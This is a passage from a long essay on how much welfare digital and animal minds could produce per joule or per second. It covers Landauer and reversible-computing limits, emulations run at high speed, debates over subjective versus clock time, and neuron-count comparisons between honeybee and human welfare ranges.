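| The brain's whole state, ten times a second | 10^16 | 35,000 |
| Every bit that an ordinary computer would erase | 10^17 | 3,500 |

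If experience needs no records, physics sets no fixed ceiling on welfare per joule, though errors still limit any real machine. At the error rate assumed earlier, error correction alone takes about 3 × 10^8 erasures per brain-second, which allows about 10^12 brain-seconds per joule. If experience needed 100 records per brain-second, this limit would be practically unchanged. Needing 10^12 would lower it about 3,000-fold, and needing 10^17 would cancel the whole advantage of reversible computing.

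The local version of the proposal does not change the upper bound. If the emulation needs only blank bits to fill during the run, the operators can blank them again by reversing the run and then reuse them. The emulation experiences an arrow of time even though the machine as a whole uses up no negentropy.

Uncomputing, which runs the computation backwards, roughly doubles the energy that a reversible chip uses. If only the forward run produces experience, half of that energy produces none. If both runs do, the experience also doubles, so welfare per joule is the same as for a single run without uncomputing.

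The difference can be much larger than twofold when memory is short. In one of Bennett's schemes, the computer works out the first half of a program, uses the result to work out the second half, and then uncomputes the first half. It applies the same method to each half, and so on down to short stretches. Doubling the program's length then triples the work. A program of 1,024 stretches takes 3^10 (59,049) runs, about 58 per stretch and roughly half of them backwards. The computer needs only about a dozen saved copies of its state at a time. If every run produces experience, a mind in pain suffers each moment about 58 times. If repeated runs add nothing, welfare per joule falls about 58-fold.

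Finney raised an even more extreme case, a computer that moves through its program by the random jostling of molecules. Without a push, it is as likely to step backwards as forwards. With a push of 0.01 kT per step, it advances by an average of one net step for every 200 it takes. Finney noted that if running an experience more often gives it more weight, such computers would contain an unexpectedly large share of all experience.

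Most of this repetition probably adds nothing. With that push, the computer rarely falls back more than a few hundred steps, whereas a tenth of a second of experience takes about 10^16 steps in the middle estimate. Bostrom argues that a single gate is too simple to have an experience of its own, and the same argument applies to such short fragments.

With no push at all, however, the computer would use no energy and would eventually wander back and forth across whole moments. If it took one step at a time, crossing a single moment would require about 10^32 steps, or about 3 × 10^15 years at a billion steps per second. If every crossing counts as an experience, this machine has unlimited welfare per joule, although very little per year. Someone who finds that absurd can require that a mind make net progress through its computation. Progress at any finite speed uses up some negentropy, so welfare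 per joule again has an upper bound, which depends on how slowly the mind runs.

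## A simulated brain run a million times faster than a living one

A mind on reversible hardware uses less energy per moment of experience when it runs slowly, but several writers expect digital minds to run very fast. If a computer ran the woman's emulation a million times faster than her living brain, she would live through a year every 31 seconds and a thousand years in about eight and a half hours. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) give these figures in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* and think such a machine should be physically possible without shrinking the brain or rewriting its software.

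### How fast a machine the size of a brain could run

The fastest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's spikes, conduct signals at about 150 metres per second. A spike therefore takes at least a millisecond to travel 15 centimetres, roughly the length of a brain. Light covers the same distance in half a nanosecond, two million times faster. Signals in cables and optical fibres usually travel at between half and two-thirds of the speed of light, which is still about a million times faster than a spike.

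Neurons are also slow. The fastest fire about 1,000 times a second, or once a millisecond. A modern transistor can switch in a few picoseconds, hundreds of millions of times faster. But each useful step of computation requires a chain of transistors to switch one after another, so chips run at only a few billion cycles a second, a few million times the firing rate of the fastest neurons.

Signal delay is the tighter limit because it depends on the size of the machine. If a signal takes a time τ to cross the living brain, and the machine is L metres across, the emulation can keep the brain's timing only if

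speed-up ≤ τc/L

where c is the speed of light. With τ at one millisecond, this allows a speed-up of two million for a machine 15 centimetres across, but only 1,000 for a data centre 300 metres across. At a million times real time, a signal would take a microsecond to cross that data centre, which would put a delay of one subjective second between the two sides of the woman's brain.

Present hardware could not come close to a million-fold speed-up. If emulating a brain takes 10^16 FLOP per simulated second, that speed-up would need 10^22 FLOP per second, the realistic output of about five million accelerators like NVIDIA's Rubin. Memory is also too slow. An emulation that updated each neuron once per simulated millisecond would have one nanosecond for each update, while a chip typically waits around 100 nanoseconds for data from its main memory. One such wait per update would limit the speed-up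 to about 10,000-fold.

Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to think at least thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions, given enough hardware. The Margolus-Levitin theorem permits such speeds, since its limit for a machine holding a billionth of a joule is more than 10^23 steps per second.

### The heat that a faster mind gives off

A living brain could not run much faster on its own energy supply. According to *Energetics of the brain and AI*, a spike costs about 10^-10 joules, and an average of more than 3.1 spikes per second in every neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. An emulation can draw more power, but then it has to get rid of more heat:

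power = speed-up × energy per subjective second

A subjective second, one second of the emulation's own life, takes one brain-second of computing. At the brain's own efficiency this uses 20 joules, so running a million times faster takes 20 megawatts. That would heat a brain's weight of water from body temperature to boiling in about 20 milliseconds. A sphere 15 centimetres across producing that much heat would have to shed more than four times as much from each square centimetre as the surface of the Sun does.

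The next table uses the middle estimate of the brain's computation. Its last column assumes that cooling can remove 100 watts from each square centimetre of the sphere's surface, or about 70 kilowatts in total. Powerful chips today also give off roughly 100 watts per square centimetre.

| Hardware | Joules per subjective second | Power in real time | Power at a million times real time | Speed-up that cooling allows |
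|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 chips | 10,000 | 10 kilowatts | 10 gigawatts | 7 |
| As efficient as a living brain | 20 | 20 watts | 20 megawatts | 3,500 |
| Best conventional chips | 2 | 2 watts | 2 megawatts | 35,000 |
| Landauer limit at 300 K | 0.00029 | 0.29 milliwatts | 290 watts | 240 million |

To run a million times faster than a living brain, a brain-sized machine must use no more than about 240 times the Landauer minimum energy. Making the machine smaller shortens the signal delays but leaves less surface for cooling. In a sphere one centimetre across, signals travelling at the speed of light would allow a speed-up of 30 million, but the surface could shed only about 300 watts, which would limit the speed-up to one million even at the Landauer limit.

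On hardware that erases bits, the energy per subjective second stays roughly the same at any speed, because the emulation goes through the same erasures in less time. But current leaks for as long as a chip is on, so a faster run wastes less energy per subjective second. Close to the Landauer limit, faster erasure releases more heat per bit, as the glass-bead experiment showed.

Reversible hardware behaves differently, because adiabatic switching saves energy only when it is slow. With the leaky reversible gates from the earlier example, a subjective second again takes 10^17 steps. If each simulated millisecond needs at least 100 consecutive steps, then at 100 times real time each step can last up to 100 nanoseconds, which is also the most efficient length. Running the simulation any faster requires shorter, less efficient steps. A machine with 10^12 such gates would perform as follows.

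| Speed-up | Time per step (nanoseconds) | Joules per subjective second | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.2 | 20 watts |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 1 kilowatt |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 100 kilowatts |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 1 gigawatt |

Above a few hundred times real time, the reversible machine's energy use per subjective second grows in proportion to its speed, and its power grows with the square of its speed. At about 2,000 times real time, it uses as much energy as the best conventional chips, which need 2 joules per subjective second at any speed. The last row probably overstates the loss, because the formula holds only while a step is much longer than the circuit's charging time. At that speed, a reversible circuit would lose about as much energy as an ordinary one, so a mind cannot run at the full speed of electronics and still get the full energy savings of reversible computing.

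### Whether a fast day of pain counts as a thousand days

Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe an emulation that runs a thousand times faster than a brain and watches someone drop a coffee mug. The emulation can finish the newspaper and send a few emails before the mug lands, because one second of clock time is 17 minutes of subjective time. They distinguish this from misjudging how much time has passed. A stimulant can make thoughts race, but it probably does not change the speed of the brain's basic computations.

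In "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky ask whether an emulation sentenced to four years in prison should serve four calendar years or four subjective years. The first could mean millennia of its own time, and the second could be over in two days. They propose the "Principle of Subjective Rate of Time", under which subjective duration counts wherever the length of an experience matters morally, but they don't argue for it.

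Shulman and Bostrom rely on the same idea when they list ways digital minds could get more welfare from resources than people do. On this view, a day of pain for a mind running at a thousand times real time is a thousand days of pain, nearly three years. At a million times, it is about 2,700 years. They cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that doubling a mind's speed takes close to twice the hardware, up to speeds well beyond a human's. A rich digital mind could therefore buy itself more subjective time. Because the benefit goes to someone who already exists, it matters even to people who think creating extra happy beings does no good.

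In a 2020 report for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, Jason Schukraft argued that the badness of a pain is its felt intensity multiplied by its felt duration. If the same electric shock hurts one animal more than another, what matters morally is how bad it feels, not the strength of the current, and Schukraft saw no reason to treat duration differently. *The subject in subjective time*, a forum post that also discusses why subjective time should matter, criticises this defence as too thin because it ignores the idea that time measures how much of an experience there is.

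In *Episode #16* of the podcast Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), Sandberg discusses "time compression" in computing, including the value of being first, crashes caused by automated trading, and the loss of control when fast systems deal with slow ones. A Gizmodo article that quotes him on the ethics of emulation raises the question of whether emulations have "time-rate rights", such as a right to live in real time.

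These problems would affect the woman's emulation too. At a million times real time, a sentence that her sister took three seconds to say would last 35 days for the emulation. Even if subjective time is the right measure of pain, a faster life could be much worse for somebody who cares about people living at ordinary speed.

### Mogensen's argument against felt duration

The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025) that a pain is no worse merely because it feels longer than another pain of the same intensity and clock duration. He asks what felt duration could consist of, and then whether that thing matters.

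A difference in subjective time affects welfare only if the experience itself differs, not just beliefs about how long it lasted. Someone who was in pain for six minutes and thinks it was five is no better off for the mistake. A fast emulation's own impressions do not settle whether its experience differs, because its usual pace would presumably feel normal to it, as a person's does.

People in car crashes often report that time slowed down. One theory, proposed by Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips, is that a burst of mental activity makes outside events seem slow by comparison. This fits an experiment by Chess Stetson and colleagues in which people in a frightening free fall could not make out faster visual changes than usual. Mogensen finds the theory plausible but sees no reason why a pain should be worse because other thoughts move faster alongside it. Faster thoughts might make a pain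 more intense, for example by drawing attention to it, but that would not change its duration.

Another theory holds that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that an event feels longer when it fills more of them. Michael Herzog and colleagues found some evidence for frames by showing people a stream of vertical lines with small sideways shifts. Two opposite shifts less than about 450 milliseconds apart cancelled out in what people saw. With shifts at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled, although the last two were closer together. This suggests that vision updates in blocks. However, Mogensen cites a review that found such evidence unpersuasive.

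Mogensen argues that even if experience comes in frames, their number is not the basic measure of how bad a pain is. A mind with continuous experience seems possible, and if its unbroken stretch of consciousness counted as one frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse for it than one second. He therefore considers two possible further reasons why frames should matter.

1. More frames might reveal brief peaks of pain that a slower mind would average out. Suppose the badness of a pain is the square of its intensity. A pain that alternates between 2 and 8 then has an average badness of 34, while a steady pain of 5 has a badness of 25. This makes no difference to a pain of constant intensity.
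2. Consciousness might switch on and off, with a gap after each frame. If a frame lasts x milliseconds and a gap lasts y, closing the gaps makes a pain worse by a factor of at most 1 + y/x. With frames of 50 milliseconds and gaps of 100, that factor is 3. For a millionfold increase, people would have to be conscious for only about a millionth of their waking lives.

Mogensen adds that the second candidate does not really support felt duration, since the pain is worse because it fills more clock time. In *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, he also answers Schukraft's comparison with intensity. The strength of a shock corresponds to the time a hand spends on a hot stove, and its felt badness corresponds to how long the burning sensation lasts. A person can care only about how long the sensation lasts and still measure it with a clock.

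### Copies of one life at different speeds

Many people find the case of digital copies more persuasive than any theory of felt duration. Mogensen imagines that probes record everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman called Simone, from birth to death. Computers then replay her neural activity, one taking decades and another less than an hour. Each run performs the same computations, so the copies have the same experiences if functionalism is true, which Mogensen grants for the sake of argument. It seems to follow that all the copies have equally good lives, and that this must be because their lives last equally long in subjective time.

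Mogensen considers two arguments for saying that the lives are equally good. The first is that nobody living them could tell them apart. Comparing experiences of different lengths requires matching their moments, and matching them by either clock time or subjective time already assumes an answer to whether clock time matters. A neutral test would accept any one-to-one matching in which the subject could not tell the matched moments apart. But if a mind with almost no memory is in constant pain for one second in one case and in the same pain for two seconds in another, the two pains pass this test, because each instant t in the first can be matched with the instant 2t in the second. The longer pain is surely worse, so experiences that pass the test need not be equally bad.

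The second argument is that only the order of the steps matters in a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, so the time between steps should not matter to a mind that is a computation. Mogensen replies that this treats a gap in the model as a fact about minds, because experience takes place in time and the model leaves time out.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum answered that the case does not depend on computers. If two brains go through identical physical events, one at twice the speed of the other, it is hard to believe that the slower one suffers twice as much. Mogensen replied that his objection applies to any model without a clock, but he also said that he had offered no positive argument that the two brains differ in welfare. When the commenter asked what a timeless model fails to explain about consciousness, Mogensen answered only that experience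 unfolds in time. His replies do not refute the commenter's judgment about the two brains.

Counting events in the brain, instead of matching instants, also answers the case of constant pain. Two seconds of pain in a working brain contain about twice as many spikes as one second, so the longer pain is worse. A fast copy and a slow copy of Simone contain exactly the same events, so their pains are equally bad. Mogensen warns that there may be no common unit for how much very different minds think, but that problem does not arise between copies of the same person. He could still ask why the number of events should matter to how bad a pain is. The same question applies to clock time, and he allows in his draft *Welfare and felt duration* (2023) that perhaps neither kind of duration matters fundamentally.

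In another comment, a reader pointed out that lowering a chip's clock speed only lengthens the pauses between bursts of signals, without slowing the signals themselves. If nothing happens during a pause, its length seems no more important than the length of a dreamless sleep. By this reasoning, Mogensen's own formula counts against his conclusion about digital minds. A dedicated circuit that updated a neuron in one nanosecond and then waited for the rest of a millisecond would have y/x close to a million, and running it without the pauses would produce a million times as much pain per second.

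The alternative, that a paused mind is still in pain, is very hard to accept. It implies that if operators stopped the woman's emulation in the middle of a headache and left the machine idle for a year, her headache would last a year. This argument is weaker for a machine in which each processor simulates many neurons in turn, because some part of the emulation is always running.

### What flicker tests reveal about animals

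If the speed of experience matters, differences in it between species might matter too. Schukraft gave about a 70 per cent chance that some animals spend at least half their waking lives experiencing time at least twice as fast as others. He used 13 measures, including reaction times and features of the nervous system, to estimate that species differ by a factor of 100 at most, with humans near the middle. Songbirds and honeybees may have 2 to 10 times as many subjective moments per second as people.

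The most widely available measure is the critical flicker-fusion frequency, the rate at which a flashing light begins to look steady. It is about 60 flashes per second for people, 146 for the pied flycatcher, a small bird, and 15 for the leatherback turtle. Rethink Priorities' *Does critical flicker-fusion frequency track the subjective experience of time?*, also by Schukraft, counts more than 70 species with measured values, from about 7 to 200 flashes per second.

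Researchers obtain these values either by training an animal to respond to flicker or by recording the retina's electrical response to a flashing light. In one behavioural test, chickens get food when they choose correctly between a flickering window and a steady one. The retina often follows faster flashes than the animal's behaviour reveals, so the two methods can give different values for the same species. The behavioural test is closer to what the animal consciously sees.

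Both tests measure how finely vision divides time, not how much an animal experiences per second. The threshold falls in dim light, but people's experience doesn't seem to slow down when they enter a dark room. The tests also put animals that rely on hearing or smell, such as bats and guinea pigs, at a disadvantage. The tsetse fly's vision divides time very finely, but if its behaviour is mostly automatic, it may gain little from extra conscious moments in which to decide. Even if the threshold does track subjective time, one twice as high doesn't necessarily mean that experience runs twice as fast.

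Schukraft gave about a 40 per cent chance that flicker thresholds roughly track subjective time under ideal conditions, in animals that live in bright places, rely on sight and behave flexibly. A few experiments provide limited but direct evidence against this, suggesting that the thresholds do not match differences in how long animals judge events to be. Haarlem found that thresholds vary substantially between healthy people and stay stable in each person over time, yet few people would conclude that the same headache is worse for those who can see faster flicker.

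Schukraft notes in *Research summary* that only a handful of studies have tried to measure differences in subjective time directly, all of them in humans. Mogensen puts the chance of morally relevant differences between species at 10 to 30 per cent, mainly because he doubts that differences in subjective time would matter if they existed. The animal evidence is therefore a poor guide to the emulation. Engineers would know exactly how much faster she runs than her original, because both go through the same events, whereas a bee and a person share no such events to compare.

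### Which limit applies to a fast mind

The two ways of measuring a pain's length give very different results when the same mind runs a million times faster.

| Measure of duration | Welfare per second | Welfare per joule, erasing hardware | Welfare per joule, reversible hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective time | A million times higher | About the same | Lower |
| Clock time | The same | About a million times lower | Lower still |

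If welfare is counted in subjective time, the Landauer limit caps it on hardware that erases bits at 3,500 brain-seconds per joule in the middle estimate, however fast the mind runs. Heat removal and signal speed separately limit welfare per second. A brain-sized machine at the Landauer limit would reach the signal limit first, when running about two million times as fast as a living brain.

If welfare is measured by clock time rather than subjective time, neither limit on operations applies. The operators could slow the woman's emulation a thousandfold, cutting its power on 2026 chips from 10 kilowatts towards 10 watts, and still produce as much welfare per second. Slowing it further would keep raising welfare per joule until leaking current and error correction used most of the power. Memory would be the remaining limit, because every mind would count equally however slowly it ran. A kilogram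 of ordinary matter could store about 10^10 brain states and so produce welfare 10^10 times as fast as one person, compared with 10^23 times if subjective time counted and heat were no obstacle.

Given the arguments about pauses and identical brains, subjective time is the better measure for copies of one emulation. The per-joule limit is then the one that restricts a civilisation with a fixed stock of energy, which would gain almost nothing by speeding up its minds. Speeding them up would greatly benefit a civilisation with plenty of energy but little time.

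## The honeybee and the human: neuron counts as a measure of welfare

Brain-seconds per joule measure welfare only for minds like a human's. A smaller mind takes less computing to run, but it may also feel less. Comparing it with a human mind requires the welfare range of each, which is the difference between the best and worst momentary welfare an individual can have. The honeybee is a good test case because its brain is tiny and researchers have published an estimate of its welfare range.

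### The two brains

A honeybee's brain takes up about one cubic millimetre. BioNumbers' *Number of neurons in brain* lists 960,000 neurons for the honeybee. *Arthropod spatial cognition* reports about 810,000 for worker bees, of which 430,000 are in the optic lobes, the parts that process vision. According to *Imaging Live Bee Brains using Minimally-Invasive Diagnostic Radioentomology*, the brain weighs about a milligram, a hundredth of the bee's weight.

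The figure for the brain's power is much less reliable. Watchtower, a religious publisher, quotes the computing magazine *Byte* as putting it below 10 microwatts. That is up to 10 watts per kilogram of brain, close to the human brain's 13, so the figure is at least plausible. A summer hive of some 55,000 bees eats roughly 1,800 kilocalories a day, which is about 1.6 milliwatts for each bee's whole body.

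| | Honeybee | Human | Human figure divided by bee figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 960,000 | 86 billion | 90,000 |
| Brain mass | 1 milligram | 1.5 kilograms | 1.5 million |
| Brain power | 10 microwatts | 20 watts | 2 million |
| Body power | 1.6 milliwatts | 100 watts | 63,000 |

On these figures, the bee has 17 times as many neurons per gram of brain as a human and 22 times as many per watt. Some bees have even more neurons per gram. The University of Arizona's *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists Studying Animal Brains* reports about 2 million neurons per milligram in a metallic green sweat bee.

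### How large the bee's welfare range might be

The simplest rule makes the welfare range proportional to the number of neurons. A more general rule is

bee's range / human's range = (960,000 / 86 billion)^a

The exponent a sets how quickly the range grows with the number of neurons. If a is 1, the range is proportional to that number, and the bee's range is 0.000011 of a human's. If a is 1/2, the range is proportional to the square root of that number, and the bee's is 0.0033 of a human's. If a is 0, the two ranges are equal.

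Rethink Priorities instead searched the scientific literature on 11 farmed species for more than 100 traits that might indicate how intense their feelings can be. One was reversal learning, the ability to stop a response that used to bring a reward and switch to another. The method assumed that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experience, and that such experience evolved to help animals learn, make decisions and notice what matters to them.

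The researchers combined several models of how these traits relate to welfare, one of which uses neuron counts. They adjusted the results for flicker thresholds and for the chance that the animal feels anything. The median estimate for the bee was 0.071 of a human's welfare range, with a 90 per cent interval from 0 to 0.461.

That puts bees above salmon, which score 0.056. Rethink Priorities also finds this ranking implausible, but it knows no non-arbitrary way to change the scores, and it calls all its estimates placeholders. It recorded most traits as present or absent, although many come in degrees. It also accepts that its estimates may be too high because published studies seldom report that an animal lacks a trait, although it counted a lack of evidence for a trait against the animal.

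Fischer's *New Open Access Book* presents *Weighing Animal Welfare*, the book that grew out of the project. The book raises the estimates for black soldier flies from 0.013 to about 0.07 and for shrimp from 0.031 to 0.27, so estimates for small animals can change several-fold when the same team revisits them. A power law with an exponent of about 0.19 roughly fits the book's estimates and would give a bee 0.12.

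The next table compares the two brains under each rule. Each entry after the first column of numbers is the bee's welfare range per gram or per watt, divided by the human's.

| Rule | Bee's welfare range (human = 1) | Per gram of brain | Per watt of brain | Per watt of body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square of neurons | 1.2 × 10^-10 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.000008 |
| Proportional to neurons | 0.000011 | 17 | 22 | 0.7 |
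| Square root of neurons | 0.0033 | 5,000 | 6,700 | 210 |
| Rethink Priorities' median | 0.071 | 110,000 | 140,000 | 4,500 |
| Same range for both | 1 | 1.5 million | 2 million | 63,000 |

The human's welfare range is always at least as large as the bee's, but under every rule except the first, the bee's is larger per gram and per watt of brain, by a factor of about 20 to 2 million. The human is ahead per gram and per watt only if welfare range scales with neuron count raised to a power above about 1.25. Counting the whole body's energy use lowers that threshold to just under 1, so the human is slightly ahead if welfare range is proportional to neuron count.

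### Why a bigger brain might feel more

Neuron counts are attractive partly because scientists can measure them and because they roughly match common opinion. Humans have more neurons than chimpanzees, which have more than dogs, which have more than chickens. Shriver, in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can’t Tell Us about Moral Weight*, examined the case for using them in a report for Rethink Priorities. A human has about 390 times as many neurons as a chicken, so on the proportional rule 5,000 chickens count for as much as 13 people. (Shriver's own worked example favours helping ten people over 5,000 chickens, but only because the chickens' total is half what it should be.)

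A more theoretical case for counting neurons starts from Bostrom's argument that two copies of a brain have twice as much experience as one. If he is right, it would be odd if wiring the copies together, one connection at a time, destroyed half of that experience. A large brain might then contain more experience than a small one, much as two brains contain more than one.

To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. In one kind of experiment on these patients, researchers flash the word TAXABLE so that one half of the brain sees TAX and the other ABLE. The patient says "tax" while the left hand writes "able". *Is brain size morally relevant*, a Reducing Suffering essay by Brian Tomasik, treats the possibility of splitting one brain into two individuals as a reason to give larger brains more weight. Tomasik also sees a reason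 not to, since a few active pain neurons might feel like the worst thing in the world to a tiny brain. He remains undecided, but thinks small brains probably deserve more weight than their share of neurons would give them.

*Experience size* (Trammell, 2024) proposes that experiences differ in size as well as intensity. An ache in both legs, for example, might be larger than an ache in one leg without being more intense. The larger ache would contain more pain, just as a larger population can contain more welfare than a smaller one whose members are equally happy. If larger brains have larger experiences, they could have more welfare even if no single feeling is more intense.

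The duplication argument also suggests a reason for the square root. Suppose N identical brains share the same senses and muscles. Together they feel N times as much as one brain, but they also send N times as strong a signal to the muscles, so the animal overreacts to everything. Evolution could correct this by weakening each brain's feelings, by weakening the muscles' response to a given feeling, or both. If it divides the correction equally, each weakens by a factor of √N, and the total amount of feeling is

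N / √N = √N

The equal division is only a guess. The total would be no greater than for one brain if evolution weakened only the feelings, and N times as great if it weakened only the response. The answer also depends on how many stages one counts between the senses and the muscles. With separate stages for sensing an injury, minding it and reacting to it, an equal division makes the total the cube root of N times that of one brain, because the corrections to sensing and minding both reduce the feeling.

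Other writers think that welfare grows faster than brain size. *On moral scaling laws* argues that if interactions between different kinds of component each contributed to experience, moral weight would grow with the product of their numbers, so doubling two kinds of component would quadruple it. *Super additivity of consciousness* argues that it would be absurd for ten animals with 100-gram brains to matter about as much as one with a 1-kilogram brain, since large, complex structures probably create consciousness. This view favours the human brain, but it rests on an intuition about complexity, and it cannot be tested with human reports because all humans have brains of similar size.

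### What extra neurons do

Shriver found no good evidence that more neurons mean more intense pain. In one study, people with a thicker cortex in certain regions were more sensitive to painful heat. But chronic pain usually goes with less brain tissue in regions associated with pain. In 2013 Tor Wager and colleagues trained an algorithm to detect acute physical pain from brain scans. It was right more than 90 per cent of the time, and it relied on regions where activity fell during pain as well as those where it rose.

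These studies are evidence against a simple rule, but only weak evidence about bees. Human brains differ far less from one another than from a bee's, and researchers cannot use a scan to compare how strongly two people feel pain. The studies could easily miss a relationship that holds across a 90,000-fold difference in neurons.

Shriver also imagines taking a small network of neurons and replacing one direct connection with a chain of five extra neurons, each of which always makes the next one fire. The network now has 62.5 per cent more neurons but still turns the same inputs into the same outputs. It is hard to believe that its capacity for welfare has grown by the same proportion. Real brains tend to prune useless neurons, so the example does not rule out neuron counts as a rough guide, but it suggests that capacity for welfare depends on what neurons do.

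Much of the work of a larger brain's extra neurons may be to improve precision. Tait, Chicco and Naug (2024) note in *Brain energy metabolism as an underlying basis of slow and fast cognitive phenotypes in honeybees* that a brain can reduce noise by averaging the output of many neurons, but this uses more energy. If the noise in each neuron is independent, averaging 100 times as many neurons reduces the noise tenfold, and the animal can distinguish about ten times as many levels of pain.

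The philosopher Henry Shevlin describes two possible effects of such precision. On the "compression account", the scale gains finer steps but the worst pain stays as bad as before. On the "expansion account", the extra steps push the ends of the scale further apart. Shriver sees no particular reason to prefer expansion. If every distinguishable step added the same amount of welfare, this calculation would again give the square root of the number of neurons.

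An evolutionary argument suggests that the bee's range could be as large as the human's. Pain steers an animal away from threats to its survival and reproduction, and a beetle can face a threat as serious for it as any that a person faces. Tatjana Višak concludes that the two experiences matter equally, provided that brains represent such threats in roughly similar ways. The argument depends mostly on this condition, because a pain only has to outweigh the animal's other feelings to control behaviour, and it can do that in a bee whether all the bee's feelings are faint or all are strong.

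Neuron counts are also a loose guide to intelligence. African elephants have three times as many neurons as humans. Bumblebees play and can use one sense to recognise objects they learned through another, and honeybees can adapt when the reward moves to a different smell. Processing power also depends on the number of connections, the distance between neurons and how quickly each neuron can fire again, and small brains have the advantage in some of these respects. Greater intelligence need not mean greater suffering. A person can make a pain easier to bear by remembering that it will soon be over, which a bee may be unable to do.

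### Many minds in one brain

A large brain might also contain more welfare because it contains more than one mind. Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, examine the idea that parts of a brain have experiences that the person who speaks for the brain cannot report. The argument has two premises:

1. Some parts of a brain would be conscious if they operated alone.
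2. If a part would be conscious alone, it is still conscious inside a larger conscious brain.

One argument for the first premise is that if an insect with 10,000 neurons can feel, a similar number of neurons in a human brain might feel too. The second premise brings to mind a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, in which a billion people in China use radios to act out the signals of one brain. Block offered it as an objection to functionalism, but some philosophers accept that the whole system would be conscious while each person in it remained conscious.

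Even small probabilities give large results. Suppose each premise has a 20 per cent chance of being true and, if both are, there is a 20 per cent chance that every 10,000 neurons form a conscious part. A human brain would contain 8.6 million such parts. If the brain otherwise has one mind, the expected number of minds is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 8,600,000 + 0.992 × 1 ≈ 68,800

The same formula gives a bee about 1.8 minds, so a human would have roughly 39,000 times as many. If the minds were equally capable of welfare, the bee's brain would still produce about 38 times as much welfare per gram as the human's.

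Fischer and colleagues give both premises low probabilities. Scientific theories of consciousness mostly identify brain activity that accompanies people's reports of experience. Finding similar activity in a cluster of neurons does not show that the cluster is conscious, any more than it would for a pair of interacting electrons. Functionalism gives little support either, since it requires mental states to have the right relations to the senses, behaviour and one another. A fly-sized piece of human cortex is very unlikely to do what a fruit fly's brain does, because it evolved to contribute to a whole human, while the fly's brain evolved to run a whole fly.

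The hidden minds would also have to feel pleasure or pain that matched the person's own. If their feelings were unrelated to what the person reports, nobody could tell whether helping the person helped the hidden minds. Fischer and colleagues add that theories permissive enough to imply that small clusters of neurons have minds would also tend to imply that mites do. A person carries some 1.5 to 2.5 million mites, which together have about 1 per cent as many neurons as the person's brain. Counting minds in this way would raise the importance of tiny animals along with that of humans.

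### Welfare per FLOP

The same questions arise for machines. One recent calculation assumes that a digital mind gets as much welfare from each FLOP as a healthy human does. At Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP per second, a human brain performs 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so each FLOP would be worth about 3 × 10^-23 years of healthy human life. The most cost-effective hardware in late 2023 performed 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, so a dollar would buy the equivalent of about 70 minutes of healthy human life.

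A companion estimate based on energy divides 10^15 FLOP per second by the 80 watts that a resting human body uses. This gives 1.25 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, about five times the efficiency of the best AI chip in its data. If chips improved by 30 per cent a year, they would catch up in about six years. With Sharma's more realistic figure of 10^12 FLOP per joule for 2026, the gap is 12.5-fold and would take almost ten years to close at that rate.

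Both estimates come from one author, who thinks they probably overstate digital welfare because humans certainly feel and present AI systems may not. The author knows of no principled way to get a better figure. The estimates could also be too low, because nothing suggests that evolution minimised the FLOP needed to feel content, and a program written for that purpose might produce far more welfare per FLOP.

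A single figure for welfare per FLOP also assumes the proportional rule, that a system with twice the computation has twice the welfare, whatever it computes. Shriver's chain of useless neurons is as much a problem for counting FLOP as for counting neurons, since a program can use FLOP on simulating inactive synapses. The figure therefore only measures how much computation it takes to run human-like minds on a particular kind of program. We cannot use it to work out how much welfare a chatbot has, even if we know the chatbot's FLOP exactly.

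### The size of the most efficient mind

Suppose a mind needs C operations per second and its welfare range is proportional to C^a. A machine that performs B operations per second can run B/C such minds, and their combined range is proportional to

(B/C) × C^a = B × C^(a − 1)

If a is greater than 1, the machine produces the most welfare by running one enormous mind. If a equals 1, the size of the minds makes no difference. If a is less than 1, dividing the machine among smaller minds produces more welfare, down to the smallest size that can feel anything.

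The limits depend heavily on the rule used to compare bee and human welfare. In the middle estimate, a joule used at the Landauer limit runs a human brain for 3,500 seconds. If the computing needed grows in proportion to neurons, the same joule runs a bee's brain for about 310 million seconds. Those bee-seconds are worth only 3,500 human seconds under the proportional rule, about a million under the square-root rule, 22 million under Rethink Priorities' median, and the full 310 million if bees and humans have equal welfare ranges.

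Emulating a bee might take more computing than its neuron count suggests. Watchtower also reports ten trillion electrical and chemical events per second in a bee's brain. If reproducing each event took one FLOP, a bee would need 10^13 FLOP per second, about 90 times the 1.1 × 10^11 assumed above. That assumption is the middle estimate for a human brain, 10^16, divided by the ratio of neurons. All four results for the bee would fall by the same factor, and on the proportional rule the human emulation would then be more efficient than the bee emulation.

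Rethink Priorities sees no good argument for giving the invertebrates it studied less than a 1 per cent chance of feeling anything. If bees have a 1 per cent chance, and any feelings they have are as strong as a person's, the expected welfare per joule is still about 900 times as high for bee emulations as for human ones.

*Small animals have enormous brains for their size* calculates that, under the square-root rule, the mites on one person's body would have at least 80 times that person's moral weight. Many people would reject this conclusion, but avoiding it requires an exponent closer to 1, or a minimum size below which brains feel nothing.

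The minimum size of a feeling mind matters most if the welfare range does not grow with computation. In that case, we can use the Landauer limit to cap welfare per joule only once we know how little computation a feeling mind needs. The smallest insects have brains of about 10,000 cells or fewer, yet they fly, mate and search for hosts. At the Landauer limit, one joule could run a 10,000-neuron brain for about 30 billion seconds, or nearly a thousand years.

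## A learning program with a few dozen parameters: how little computation could feel

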